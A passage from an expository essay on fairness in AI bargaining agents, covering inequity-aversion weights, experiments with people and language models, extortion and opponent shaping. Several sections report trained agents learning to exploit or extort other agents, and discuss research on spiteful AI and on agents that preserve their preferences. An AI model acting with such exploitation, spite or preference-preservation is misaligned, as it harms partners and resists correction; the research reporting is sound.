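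Responders accepted 85.3 percent of opening offers below half from people and 86.0 percent from the AI. Participants in the third group accepted 97.6 percent of such offers. They knew that their own payment might depend on what an AI earned from someone else, which implied that their decisions could affect another participant in the same way. The chance that an offer is accepted can therefore depend on who receives the AI's share. Disclosing or concealing that an agent works for a person may change the acceptance rates the agent has to predict.

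The experiment provides little evidence about very unfair offers, because GPT-5.4 offered 40 points in 253 of its 260 opening offers. Each group also had only 26 people, who made several decisions each. As proposers, people were somewhat less generous to the AI, offering it 38 points on average compared with 42 for other people.

Earlier experiments on how people respond to machines had conflicting results. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* describes a 2003 experiment by Alan Sanfey and others in which people reacted less strongly to low offers from computers. In two experiments from 2025, people demanded more from a language model than from a person, or refused an AI's low offers more often. One of these was a repeated game, where refusing an offer may teach the machine to offer more. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* used a single round to remove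 that motive for refusing.

Fu and colleagues describe a 2022 experiment by Erlei and others in which many responders preferred a human opponent to a machine, even when this cost them money. If such people can avoid the agent during training but not afterward, the agent will have learned its curve from people who were unusually willing to bargain with a machine.

A designer therefore can't correct a human acceptance curve by adding a fixed allowance for machines. The agent needs data from people who know they are dealing with a machine and who know as much as its later partners will about whose money it is bargaining for.

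### When agents change the people they deal with

Agents that bargain with many people may change the behavior they have to predict. The evidence comes from mathematical models in which people tend to copy whoever earns more.

*Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) modeled 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers. Each proposer offered either half or a tenth of the sum, and each receiver demanded at least half or at least a tenth. When people copied high earners very closely, everyone in a population without AI ended up offering and accepting a tenth.

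Adding AI proposers that always offered half did not make the population fair. A receiver who would settle for a tenth got half from them anyway, so he had no reason to demand more. Adding AI receivers that refused anything below half did make the population fair, but it took at least 58 of them. The proposers behave much like agents with a strong guilt weight, and the receivers like agents with a very strong envy weight. In this model, as in Harvest, enforcement changed other players' behavior more than generosity did.

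The most effective agents were AI proposers that had information on the minimum each receiver would accept and offered exactly that. They gave half to receivers who demanded half and a tenth to everyone else, so demanding half became more profitable. Other receivers started demanding half too, and human proposers then had to offer more. About eight of these agents were enough to cause this change.

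Such a proposer is an anticipating agent with perfect information. It has no concern for fairness, yet it pushed the population toward fairness because it rewarded people for being hard to satisfy. An agent that knows only the population's acceptance curve would not have this effect, because it makes everyone the same offer, and a person who holds out for more gets nothing extra in a single encounter. If tolerant people earn more and others copy them, the population will come to accept lower offers, and an agent that keeps relearning the curve will lower its offers too.

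The benefit also depends on the model's settings. Across all the payoffs and copying strengths that Song and colleagues tried, populations became fully fair in about half of cases with the predicting proposers and about 88 percent with the unconditionally fair agents, though the tests of unconditionally fair agents included strict receivers as well as generous proposers. The predicting proposers also never misjudged anyone, which real agents could not match.

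*Fairness and Deception in Human Interactions with Artificial Agents* (Cimpeanu and Stewart, 2023) found that a similar scheme can have an unwanted result. In its model, each person both makes and receives offers, and a tenth of a person's interactions are with artificial agents. Each agent offers a person the amount it predicts that person will accept, and is more likely to accept more generous offers.

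The population reached one of three outcomes, depending on where it started. People became fair to everyone, remained selfish, or became fair to machines but selfish toward each other. In the last case, people had raised their demands as far as they could because the machines kept meeting them. They still offered enough for the machines to accept, but refused every offer from another person. Cimpeanu and Stewart could prevent this by making the machines more demanding, so that they had an even chance of accepting an offer of half the sum rather than a quarter.

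Neither model involved real people, who may copy higher-earning neighbors less closely or care about fairness for its own sake. But both give reason to doubt that an agent can treat the acceptance curve as fixed once it handles a large share of people's bargains.

### Income and effort the agent can't see

An inequity-averse agent with a strong guilt weight doesn't need to predict refusals, but it does need to know what everyone has. When the agent with a guilt weight of 0.6 divides $10 with a person who can't refuse, it gives her $5. If she has already earned $4 from the same job and the agent can't see it, she ends up with $9 and the agent with $5. If the agent had seen the $4, it would have given her $3, and each would have $7.

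She may instead have spent $4 on materials. An equal split then gives her $5 but leaves her with only $1 after expenses, and the agent would have had to give her $7 for both to end up with $3. In both cases the agent receives no penalty because the payoffs it can see are equal, but its gift is off by half of the amount it can't see.

Effort is harder to include because it has no obvious monetary value. If a person works all day and an agent contributes a few seconds of computation, an equal split of the pay is still perfectly fair under the Fehr–Schmidt formula. Designers could subtract the cost of her effort from her payoff, but they would have to decide what an hour of her time is worth.

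The agent might do better if it knew that its information was incomplete, but this can make it less generous. Let P be the probability that it is ahead. Giving another dollar costs the agent a dollar, reduces its guilt penalty by 2β if it is ahead, and increases its envy penalty by 2α if it is behind. It therefore gives another dollar only if

2βP − 2α(1 − P) > 1

With a guilt weight of 0.6 and the average human envy weight of 0.47, the agent shares equally only if the probability that the other person has no extra money is above about 91 percent. If the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that she has an extra $4, it gives her $3 instead of $5, which leaves a 90 percent chance that she ends up $4 behind. Raising the guilt weight to 0.9 lowers the required probability to about 71 percent. A guilt weight just above one half is enough for equal sharing only when the agent is almost certain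 of everyone's payoffs.

Hidden income changes an anticipating agent's offers by changing people's willingness to refuse. Suppose a person with the average human weights can refuse and compares total earnings. With no other income, she accepts anything above $2.42. If she has already earned $4, her minimum under the Fehr–Schmidt formula falls to 77 cents, partly because refusing would leave her ahead of the agent. An agent that begins to meet many such people will see fewer refusals and lower its offers, even though it has no information about their other income.

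If she has spent $4, however, her minimum is still $2.42. The expense leaves her further behind, but it is the same whether she accepts or refuses, so it does not affect her choice. The anticipating agent would therefore have no reason to compensate her for it, while an inequity-averse agent would, but only if it could see the expense.

### One model's fairness weights in different games

A designer may also want to measure an agent's fairness weights in one game and rely on them in another. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) estimated such weights for GPT-4o, a 2024 language model, and tested whether new training in one game carried over to others.

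They used six versions of each of three games. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, the second player saw whether the first had cooperated before choosing. In the trust game, the first player could invest money, which then grew, and the second player either returned part of it or kept it all. In the ultimatum game, the proposer chose between an even split and one particular unequal split, and a refusal left both players with 10 points rather than nothing.

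Lu and colleagues fitted the Fehr–Schmidt weights to GPT-4o's choices and compared them with estimates from an earlier experiment on 112 people. They added a third weight, kappa, for a kind of moral reasoning associated with Immanuel Kant. An agent with a high kappa judges a strategy partly by what it would earn if the other player used it too.

| | People | GPT-4o | GPT-4o trained to be "rational" | GPT-4o trained to be "moral" |
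|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envy weight (alpha) | 0.16 | 0.04 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Guilt weight (beta) | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| Kantian weight (kappa) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.41 |

GPT-4o's guilt weight is more than twice the human one and above the threshold of one half, while its envy weight is close to zero. It offered an even split 96 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for people. The human weights are lower than the averages of 0.47 and 0.33 from Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis, so even for people, an estimate from one set of games may not apply to another.

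Lu and colleagues describe GPT-4o as largely insensitive to payoffs. After the first player had cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, between 15 and 50 percent of people cooperated, depending on what they stood to gain. GPT-4o cooperated at least 90 percent of the time in every version of the game. The researchers suspect it was following a fixed rule to cooperate whenever possible.

Its choices in this role do not prove that, however, because an agent with a guilt weight of 0.61 should have cooperated in all six versions. In the version where cooperation was least attractive, cooperating gave each player 45 points, while defecting gave the second player 90 and the first 10. Defecting is worth 90 − 0.61 × 80, or about 41, to an agent with GPT-4o's guilt weight, and about 71 to one with the human weight. If cooperating had given each player only 35 points, an agent with GPT-4o's guilt weight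 would have defected, unlike one that always cooperates.

Other evidence gives more reason to doubt that GPT-4o has coherent preferences. It cooperated almost every time but predicted that other players would do so only about half to two thirds of the time, whereas people's predictions roughly matched their own behavior. Two small reasoning models from the same company, o3-mini and o4-mini, hardly cooperated. A designer who measured one model's guilt weight and then switched models could get a very different agent from the same instructions.

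### Training in one game and testing in another

Lu and colleagues then trained two versions of GPT-4o on 400 worked examples each, all from the sequential prisoner's dilemma. The "rational" version learned from examples of choices that maximized the player's own expected payoff. The "moral" version's examples gave equal weight to self-interest and Kantian reasoning (a kappa of 0.5). The approach builds on *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* (2024), in which Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi explored training language models toward cooperative moral behavior.

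The "moral" agent's training examples contained no penalty for being ahead or behind, so the agent is not inequity-averse. In theory, a Kantian player in the ultimatum game would offer less than half and accept any offer. Since each player is equally likely to take either role, two players who follow that rule earn the same on average as two who always split evenly. Self-interest then favors the unequal offer if the other player will accept it.

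The "moral" agent always offered an even split, and refused 98 percent of offers that gave it 15 points out of 100. Its fitted guilt weight of 0.44 may be left over from the original GPT-4o. The agent also expected other players to refuse unequal offers fairly often, which gave it a selfish reason to split evenly.

The "rational" agent behaved just as unexpectedly. It had learned to maximize its own payoff in one game, but as a responder in another, it gave up points to punish unfairness. A refusal left it with only 10 points, so it should have accepted every offer. It always accepted offers of 35 and 40 points, but it accepted 25 points only 24 percent of the time and never accepted 15.

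As a proposer, the "rational" agent always offered half. This was the most profitable offer if, as the agent predicted, other players accepted a 60–40 split only half the time. But people accepted that split 96 percent of the time, so offering it to them would have earned the agent about 58 points on average instead of 50. Its fair offers came from a prediction error that lowered its own earnings without harming its partners, and better information about people could have made it less fair.

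The agents also had to choose between self-driving cars that would protect their passengers and ones that would sacrifice them to save 20 pedestrians. On a scale from 0 to 100, the "rational" agent's willingness to buy the car that saved more lives was 87.5 when it imagined riding with a coworker, but only 20 with a family member. The "moral" agent's scores were about 67 and 66, respectively.

Lu and colleagues interpret this as self-interest in one agent and consistent moral reasoning in the other. The "moral" agent's scores fit that reading, but the "rational" agent's do not fit it well. A selfish buyer would want the car that protected its passengers in both cases, because it would be one of them. The "rational" agent's willingness to buy that car was 0 with a family member and about 1 with a coworker. The training changed its answers but did not produce a buyer that put its own safety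 first.

In the last test, two sellers set prices over 300 rounds. Selfish sellers competing in a single round would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93. One prompt emphasized long-run profit, and the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that undercutting a rival increases sales. The table gives average prices at the end of three runs in which each agent played against a copy of itself.

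| | Prompt about long-run profit | Prompt about undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| "Rational" agent | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| "Moral" agent | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The "moral" agent charged the least and changed its price least between prompts. Lu and colleagues consider its low prices consistent with Kantian preferences, but the utility function used to train it implies the opposite. A seller that sets its price as if its rival would charge the same has a reason to choose the monopoly price. Two such sellers would charge about 1.71 in a single round with a kappa of 0.5 and the experiment's demand formula, well above the selfish price of 1.47. The low prices must therefore have another cause, such as a general association between morality and low prices or a side effect of the small training set.

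An aversion to inequality would not protect customers either, if each seller compared its profit only with its rival's. Suppose both charge the monopoly price and earn about 34 each. If one cut its price to 1.60, its profit would rise to about 41 and its rival's would fall to 17. With a guilt weight of 0.6, this lead of 24 would reduce its reward by about 14, to about 27, so it would do better to keep the price high.

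Any guilt weight of at least one half has this effect. At exactly one half, a seller that is ahead values an outcome at the average of the two profits, and no pair of prices gives a higher average than the monopoly price. The weight that makes an agent share with a person who can't refuse would also stop it from undercutting a rival, so customers would pay higher prices. To prevent this, designers would have to include customers in the comparison, and so decide in advance whose payoffs count in every market the agent might enter.

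## How each agent can be exploited

An anticipating agent gives in to threats it believes, because it prefers a small payoff to none. An agent with a strong guilt weight shares with anyone who seems to have less than it does. People who know how an agent chooses can exploit either habit. An envy weight protects the agent from some of this exploitation but lowers both sides' payoffs.

### A demand the agent believes

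Suppose a person bargaining over $10 commits herself to rejecting any offer below $8, perhaps by handing the decision to a program she can't change. An anticipating agent can then keep $2 or nothing, so it offers $8.

A selfish responder's threat to reject a low offer is normally empty, because she would still take the offer once it was made. The commitment removes that choice, so in effect she now proposes the split and the agent accepts any positive amount.

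An agent with an envy weight of 1 refuses to make the offer, because keeping $2 while she gets $8 is worth 2 − 6 = −4 to it, and no deal is worth 0. It never accepts less than a third of the $10, so the most anyone can get from it is $6.67. At an envy weight of 5, that maximum falls to $5.45.

This protects the agent only if the person knows about its envy weight before she commits. If she finds out afterward, she and the agent both get nothing, whereas the anticipating agent would have gotten $2.

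She may also be bluffing. If she is, assume that she responds as on the invented acceptance curve, where the agent's best whole-dollar offer of $4 earns it $5.72 on average. Let c be the probability that her commitment is real. Giving in pays if

2 > (1 − c) × 5.72

This holds when c is above about 65 percent. If she demands only $6, the agent gives in once it thinks the commitment is 30 percent likely to be real, so modest bluffs are much easier to get away with.

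As with low offers, an anticipating agent has a reason to resist only if later partners can see what it does. If one refusal ended such demands, giving up $2 now would increase the agent's total discounted reward at any discount factor above about 0.35.

### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In repeated interactions, one agent can put pressure on another without announcing it. In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, Press and Dyson (2012) discovered this kind of pressure in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation again gives each player 3 points and mutual defection gives each 1.

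In one of their examples, the extorter looks only at the previous round and then cooperates with a fixed probability.

| What happened in the previous round | Chance that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 (85%) |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 1/2 (50%) |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 (27%) |
| Neither cooperated | 0 |

These numbers guarantee that, in the long run, the extorter gains three times as much as the partner over the 1 point that each would get from mutual defection, even though the strategy looks like a slightly selfish version of returning favors. Press and Dyson call this multiple the extortion factor. The partner can change the size of both gains but not their ratio.

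| How often the partner cooperates | Extorter's average score | Partner's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 3.73 | 1.91 |
| Half the time, at random | 2.56 | 1.52 |
| Never | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The partner earns most by always cooperating, even though the extorter then defects in four rounds out of eleven. An anticipating agent that predicted the extorter perfectly would therefore cooperate every time and earn an average of 1.91 points per round, well below the 3 points from mutual cooperation. Press and Dyson proved that remembering more than the last round doesn't help either.

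The partner can instead hold out for a lower factor. Press and Dyson compare this to rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game, because it hurts both players and makes sense only if the extorter might relent. If the extorter has fixed her strategy and will not reconsider it, holding out achieves nothing. An anticipating agent resists only when it predicts that resistance will work.

An agent with enough envy resists in either case. At a factor of 3, every point it gains puts it two points further behind, so an envy weight above 0.5 makes cooperation worth less than nothing to it. In general, it stops cooperating when the factor is above

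1 + 1/α

With an envy weight of 1, the limit on the extortion factor is 2, the same as in the ultimatum game, where the agent lets the other side have at most twice as much as itself. The envy weight reduces exploitation, but an extorter who knows the limit can still demand a factor just below 2 and earn almost 3.5 points per round, while the agent earns about 2.25.

### How people respond to extortion

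In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) tested whether people give in to extortion. Sixty students each played 60 rounds against a computer program, without knowing what they were playing against. Half faced an extorter with a factor of 3 or 1.5. The other half faced a generous program, designed never to earn more than its partner. Against every version, a student would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

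Students cooperated in 67.7 percent of rounds with the generous programs but only 34.2 percent with the extorters. The extorters earned more than the students they played against, but the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extorters.

When students resisted the stronger extorter by cooperating ten percentage points less often, they lost 1.1 cents per round and the program lost 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues regard this as costly punishment. The program's loss was about 2.6 times the student's, a ratio typical of experiments in which people pay to fine each other.

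Envy explains only part of this. If the students had matched the population that Fehr and Schmidt assumed, about a quarter of those facing extorters would have refused to cooperate at all, and most of the others would have cooperated fully. In the last ten rounds, a third did refuse entirely, but fewer than 14 percent cooperated fully. Many students seem to have reciprocated. They cooperated 81 percent of the time after the program had cooperated and 22 percent of the time after it had defected. This habit partly protected them even if they never realized that the program was extorting them.

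People resist extortion less when they know they are playing a machine and have time to learn. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports an experiment in which an extortionate program earned more than a generous one under these conditions. Once people had learned the game, they cooperated about as often with both programs, and more than half of the extorters ended up with more than mutual cooperation would have paid. People may see little point in punishing a program they don't expect to change.

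People also try extortion. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that it succeeded only in games where extortion could be part of a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. In other games, attempts at extortion made cooperation break down.

Unequal power also makes extortion more profitable. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, the more powerful players who used extortion earned 27.1 cents, while their weaker partners earned 16.1. When the more powerful players did not use extortion, both earned 22.1 cents.

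Artificial agents may be especially easy targets for extortion. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) reports that extortion evolves much more readily when the two players come from separate populations, as people and artificial agents do. Hilbe and colleagues also report that extorters do well if they keep their strategy fixed or change it more slowly than their partners. An agent that relearns its behavior after every few bargains is therefore likely to give in to a person who adapts more slowly.

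### Partners that shape what an agent learns

A partner can also influence what an agent learns, which researchers call opponent shaping. Press and Dyson anticipated this when they showed that one player can hold the other's average score at any level between 1 and 3, whatever the other does. By raising and lowering that level, a player could reward a learning partner for almost any behavior.

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained pairs of small language models on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. An ordinary learner updated itself after every 20 rounds and treated its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting against each other, earning 1 point each per round. They then replaced one of the learners with a shaper, which updated itself only after its partner had gone through five rounds of learning,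 so its training rewarded it for changing what the partner learned.

The shaper earned 3.96 points per round, close to the maximum of 4, and the learner earned 0.10. The shaper cut its cooperation sharply early in training, held it steady for a while, which kept the learner cooperating, and then cut it further. Learners that started out more cooperative ended up with even less.

This is worse for the victim than the extortion that Press and Dyson described, where giving in at least earns more than refusing. The learner here would have earned ten times as much by always defecting, but its experience with the shaper had led it to stop maximizing its own payoff. An anticipating agent that understood what its partner was doing would have avoided this loss. Envy might also have helped, though Garcia Segura and colleagues did not test it. With an envy weight of 1, cooperating with a defector would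 have been worth −4 rather than 0.

Freezing an agent after training would not remove the weakness if the agent still adapts during a conversation or game. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents against many randomly chosen strategies, so that the agents learned to infer what kind of partner they had and adjust to it within a 100-round game. The researchers then froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one by exploiting the way it adjusted.

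Shapers tend to arrive at much the same methods. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that the strategies agents learned when playing against ordinary learners closely matched those Press and Dyson had derived.

Weis and colleagues also found that when two agents that had learned extortion played each other, each pressured the other to cooperate, and both became more cooperative. Agents that played half their games with other learners and half with random strategies ended up cooperating without any fairness term in their reward. They defected if the researchers told them who they were facing or removed the random strategies.

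Two agents that can each exploit the other may not need a fairness motive to cooperate, which is an argument for the anticipating agent. But the argument depends on both sides being able to apply pressure and both adapting to it. It doesn't hold when a person has committed to a demand and won't adapt, or has no power to apply pressure.

### How people can take advantage of guilt

An agent with a strong guilt weight can lose money even when nobody threatens it. Suppose the agent and a person can each earn $10 for an hour's work, and the agent, whose guilt weight is 0.6, always shares until they have the same amount. If both work, each ends up with $10. If she takes the hour off, the agent gives her $5. Working makes her only $5 better off, because each dollar she earns reduces the agent's gift by 50 cents. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, the agent gives her the same amount whether she couldn't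 work or chose not to.

She can also hide money to appear poorer than she is, and the agent will give her too much. In longer games, she may appear poorer just by waiting, because the running totals that Hughes and colleagues used fade with time. If the totals keep 90 percent of their value at each step, a player who collects ten apples at once appears to have only about 3.5 apples after ten steps. A guilty agent that has been collecting steadily could then be penalized for being ahead of a player who has actually earned more.

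Suspecting people of hiding money would protect the agent but hurt honest people. Even a small chance that someone is hiding money can make the agent give less, so a few cheats could make it less generous to everyone.

In a group, a free-rider may not need to hide anything to exploit a guilty agent. In the Cleanup game, a guilty agent might have 10 apples, an unlucky agent none, and a selfish agent 20. The guilty agent can reduce its lead over the unlucky one by cleaning the river, which makes more apples grow. But the selfish agent is already in the field and may eat most of the new apples. If the guilty agent has no envy weight, it loses no reward when the selfish agent gets further ahead.

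Hughes and colleagues could avoid this problem by giving every agent in the group the guilt term. But outside a simulation, designers can't choose the motives of the people and other companies' agents that their agents will meet.

### When envy becomes spite

Envy makes an agent harder to exploit but can also make it destructive. Suppose an agent with an envy weight of 1 has $4, another player has $10, and the agent can destroy $3 of the other player's money for every $1 it spends. Each dollar spent narrows the gap by $2, which is worth more to the agent than the dollar it loses. The agent spends $3, and both players end up with $1. Their combined wealth falls from $14 to $2, while the agent's reward rises from −2 to 1.

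The agent would do this even if nobody found out, so it can't be doing it to deter anyone. In Hughes and colleagues' button games, envious agents also destroyed a richer player's apples for no gain.

Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, define a spiteful agent as one that, at least in some conditions, wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself. An envious agent fits this definition whenever it is behind. It stops wanting to harm the other player once their payoffs are equal, whereas an agent with a more general kind of spite would continue. The Fehr–Schmidt formula can also represent this more general spite. de Jong and Tuyls note that an agent with a guilt weight below zero strives for inequality. If it also has an envy weight, it gains from the other player's losses whether it is behind or ahead.

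Macé and colleagues worry most about conflicts between powerful AI systems. By its own measure, a spiteful system loses less than a selfish one when a conflict destroys resources on both sides, and gains more from winning, so it is more willing to risk a fight when a selfish system would settle. Macé and colleagues also expect an agent's preferences to last longer than its other habits, because agents generally act to preserve their preferences.

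Training could favor spite even if nobody builds it in deliberately, because other agents concede more to an opponent that seems willing to bear heavy losses, as the person demanding $8 did. Spite could also arise when developers select the highest-scoring agent in a group, because an agent can then win by harming rivals as well as by earning more. People respond to similar incentives. According to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, partners can't easily discipline extorters who earn a bonus for being more competitive.

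An agent trained on human examples might also copy people who retaliate when retaliating doesn't benefit them, or it might learn a punishment that is far too harsh. If the threat of that punishment keeps everyone cooperating during training, the agent never carries it out, so training never corrects it.

Macé and colleagues suggest judging agents by their own scores rather than by rank, using fewer zero-sum games, and screening the human examples. They still want agents to punish uncooperative behavior sometimes, and acknowledge that researchers need better tests to tell useful punishment from spite.

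Removing spite could make an agent easier to exploit, because competitors may offer worse terms to an agent they think won't fight back. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be fairly small, because competitors may not know how spiteful an agent is, or may have made their commitments before finding out. But the same reasoning weakens the case for envy as a deterrent. If partners don't know an agent's envy weight, it won't deter them from making excessive demands, and the agent will destroy value by refusing those demands.

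### Selfish, cooperative and fair personas

An experiment suggests that unconditional kindness isn't the best way to win people's cooperation. For *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,152 students in China for a preregistered study of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 70 points if both cooperated and 40 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 80 and the other got 10.

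Each student played ten rounds with a new partner every time. The two players exchanged four messages before choosing at the same moment. Some students played other people, and the rest played agents based on GPT-4, a 2023 language model. The agents differed only in a short description of their character:

- The selfish agent cared only about its own payoff.
- The cooperative agent wanted to maximize both players' payoffs and to help its partner.
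- The fair agent cared about fairness and both players' payoffs, but put its own interests somewhat ahead of its partner's.

Students cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with the cooperative agents, and least with the selfish ones. The results were similar whether or not the researchers told students that their partner was a machine.

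The cooperative agents always kept their promises, and students rated them as more trustworthy and likable than people. Yet students often promised to cooperate with them and then defected. Students were also asked to guess what other participants would do. Those who had played cooperative agents were divided over whether others would return the kindness or exploit it, while those who had played fair agents expected more cooperation than any other group.

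The fair agents sometimes broke their promises. Human experts who read the agents' reasoning attributed this mainly to avoiding risk or inequality. An agent with the Fehr–Schmidt reward could behave similarly. With a guilt weight of 0.6 and the average human envy weight, it would cooperate in this game only if it thought its partner was at least 66 percent likely to cooperate. Without the envy weight, the threshold would be 48 percent. A selfish agent would always defect, since defecting earns 10 or 30 more points, depending on what the partner does.

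Students couldn't have cooperated with the fair agents out of simple self-interest. They never met the same partner twice, and both players chose at once, so defecting always earned more. Wang and colleagues think the fair agents' behavior resembled strong reciprocity, which means being ready to cooperate but also ready to stop when others don't, and that this made students see cooperation as the norm.

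Wang and colleagues found that people cooperated most when agents broke promises occasionally. But they fitted this pattern across all three kinds of agent, which also differed in how they wrote and how intelligent they seemed, so the experiment doesn't prove that broken promises helped. A fairer test would give agents the same messages and vary only how they respond to a partner they distrust.

The personas are also weak evidence about motives. All three agents were the same model and differed only in the few sentences that described their personas. Nobody added a penalty for inequity to the model's reward. The fair agent's aim in that game came from its description, and a different description would have given it a different aim. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which behavior people reward than about which design reliably produces that behavior.

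The instructions also told the agents not to treat their partners' messages as commands. An agent whose fairness comes from a prompt has to resist partners who try to talk it out of its role, as well as partners who threaten or deceive it.

### Combining fairness with prediction

Designers could give an agent a guilt weight, an envy weight and accurate predictions of how its partners will behave. The table shows how much the two weights help against three kinds of exploitation.

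| | Selfish agent | Guilt weight 0.6, no envy | Guilt weight 0.6, envy weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person commits to refusing less than $8 of $10 | Keeps $2 | Keeps $2 | No deal |
| An extorter demands a factor of 3 | Earns 1.91 per round | Earns 1.91 per round | Earns 1 per round |
| A person who can't refuse hides $4 | Gives nothing | Gives $5 | Gives $5 |

Adding envy stops the partner from profiting from pressure, though the agent also earns less each time. Envy doesn't protect the agent from deception, so the agent also needs better information about what people have.

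A designer could also deter excessive demands without making the agent envious. Suppose the agent accepts a demand for $8 only 62 percent of the time. Someone who demands $8 then gets $4.96 on average, slightly less than the $5 she would get by asking for half. The agent still earns an average of $1.24 from people who demand $8 anyway. But the policy deters only people who know about it, and the designer has to decide that half is the right standard, a decision the anticipating agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

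An agent that cares about its partner also needs to avoid rewarding bad behavior. Garcia Segura and colleagues gave some of their shapers an extra reward for mutual cooperation. All of these shapers led their selfish partners to cooperate, and the partners earned 2.86 points per round instead of 1. When they instead rewarded a shaper with the sum of both players' payoffs, the stable outcome was that the shaper cooperated while its partner defected. Cooperating always increases the total, so a shaper with that reward has no reason to stop when its partner defects.

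The successful shaper combined a social goal with the ability to influence how its partner learned. This is promising evidence for a combined design, although it comes from one small model playing games with two choices and no conversation. Other shapers used the same ability to exploit their partners, so people dealing with such an agent would depend heavily on it having the right goal.

De Jong and Tuyls assumed that some agents in any open system would be selfish or would try to exploit the others, and let fair agents defend themselves by punishing a partner or refusing to deal with it again. In their public goods game, a third of the agents contributed nothing at first, but learned to contribute when others punished them.

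Letting agents break off contact made punishment more effective. It raised the share of neighboring agents that settled on similar contributions from about 75 percent to nearly 100 percent, although agents broke off contact after fewer than 1 percent of games. Agents that contributed little lost most of their connections, and their remaining partners were likely to punish them.

In de Jong and Tuyls's model, an agent that broke off contact got a random new partner from among the old partner's neighbors. When agents could choose new partners freely, selfish agents could seek out generous ones and exploit them. Breaking off contact also didn't work without punishment, because a selfish agent that lost a partner got no clear signal about what it had done wrong.

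These defenses work on partners who learn from their losses. *Outlearning extortioners* makes a related case for "unbending" strategies, which can lead an extorter toward fairness. If the extorter has fixed its strategy and stopped learning, the agent's best response is to find another partner. A purely selfish agent would also leave if it expected better terms elsewhere. If there is no other partner, even an agent with both defenses has to choose between bad terms and no deal.

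## Whether either agent does more than imitate fair outcomes

An agent that shares equally, resists extortion and cooperates with cooperative partners may do so without any concern for fairness. Whether that matters depends on what someone wants from the agent. They might want only fair outcomes, which a coin toss can produce when two people want the last seat on a bus. They might also want the agent to be motivated by fairness, so that it treats the unfairness of a division as a reason in itself to choose another. Or they might want it to understand what makes a division fair, for example why an even split is fair when two people did the same work but not when only one of them worked.

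An agent can have any of these without the others. A good swindler understands fairness well enough to exploit other people's sense of it, but isn't motivated by it himself. A small child may insist on equal slices of cake long before she can explain why.

### Kant's shopkeeper

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Immanuel Kant described a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same price, so that a child can buy from him as safely as anyone else. His customers get honest service, but he may be honest only because cheating would lose him business. Kant held that in that case the shopkeeper's honesty has no moral worth, even though he does what duty requires.

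The anticipating agent is designed to be fair only when fairness pays. It offers a person $5 when that offer pays best, and it would offer less if the person could neither notice the unfairness nor punish it. The dictator game, in which the other player cannot refuse, is meant to expose this motive. It has not clearly separated language models, since only five of the ten that Polachek and colleagues tested offered more when the other player could refuse.

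Another of Kant's examples fits the inequity-averse agent better. He described people so sympathetic that they enjoy making others happy. He thought their kindness deserves praise but lacks moral worth, because it comes from inclination rather than duty. An agent whose reward falls when it gets more than others resembles them, because it shares to avoid that penalty.

Neither agent meets Kant's standard, but most people apply a lower one. They would call someone fair who shared because they disliked having more than others, even if they weren't acting on a principle. By that standard, the inequity-averse agent has a claim to being fair that the anticipating agent lacks, provided its aversion really is to unfairness.

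### People also judge intentions

The Fehr–Schmidt formula penalizes a gap between two payoffs, but people also care how the gap came about. Armin Falk, Ernst Fehr and Urs Fischbacher showed this in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (2003) with four small ultimatum games. In every game the proposer could keep 8 points and offer 2. The games differed only in the proposer's alternative to that offer.

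| What else the proposer could have done | Responders who refused the 8/2 offer |
|---|---|
| Keep 5, offer 5 | 44% |
| Keep 2, offer 8 | 27% |
| Nothing else | 18% |
| Keep 10, offer nothing | 9% |

In all four games, the responder got 2 points by accepting, and both players got nothing if the responder refused. Yet responders refused about five times as often when the proposer could have offered an even split as when the proposer's only alternative was to keep everything.

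Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, accepting the offer is worth 2 − 6α whatever the alternative was. An agent therefore refuses in all four games if its envy weight α is above one third, and accepts in all four if it is lower. A mixture of agents with different weights would still refuse equally often in every game.

Unequal payoffs still mattered to some people. Almost one in five refused the offer when the proposer had no choice and so could not have meant any harm. Aversion to inequality can explain those refusals, but not the rise to 44 percent.

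Matthew Rabin had already shown how to put intentions into a utility function, in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, published in 1993. He measured a player's kindness by comparing what she gives her partner with what she could have given. Leaving aside options that waste money for everyone, her kindness is

(what the partner gets − midpoint of the most and least the partner could get) / (the most − the least)

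If she had only one option, her kindness is zero. Each player then maximizes

own payoff + partner's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

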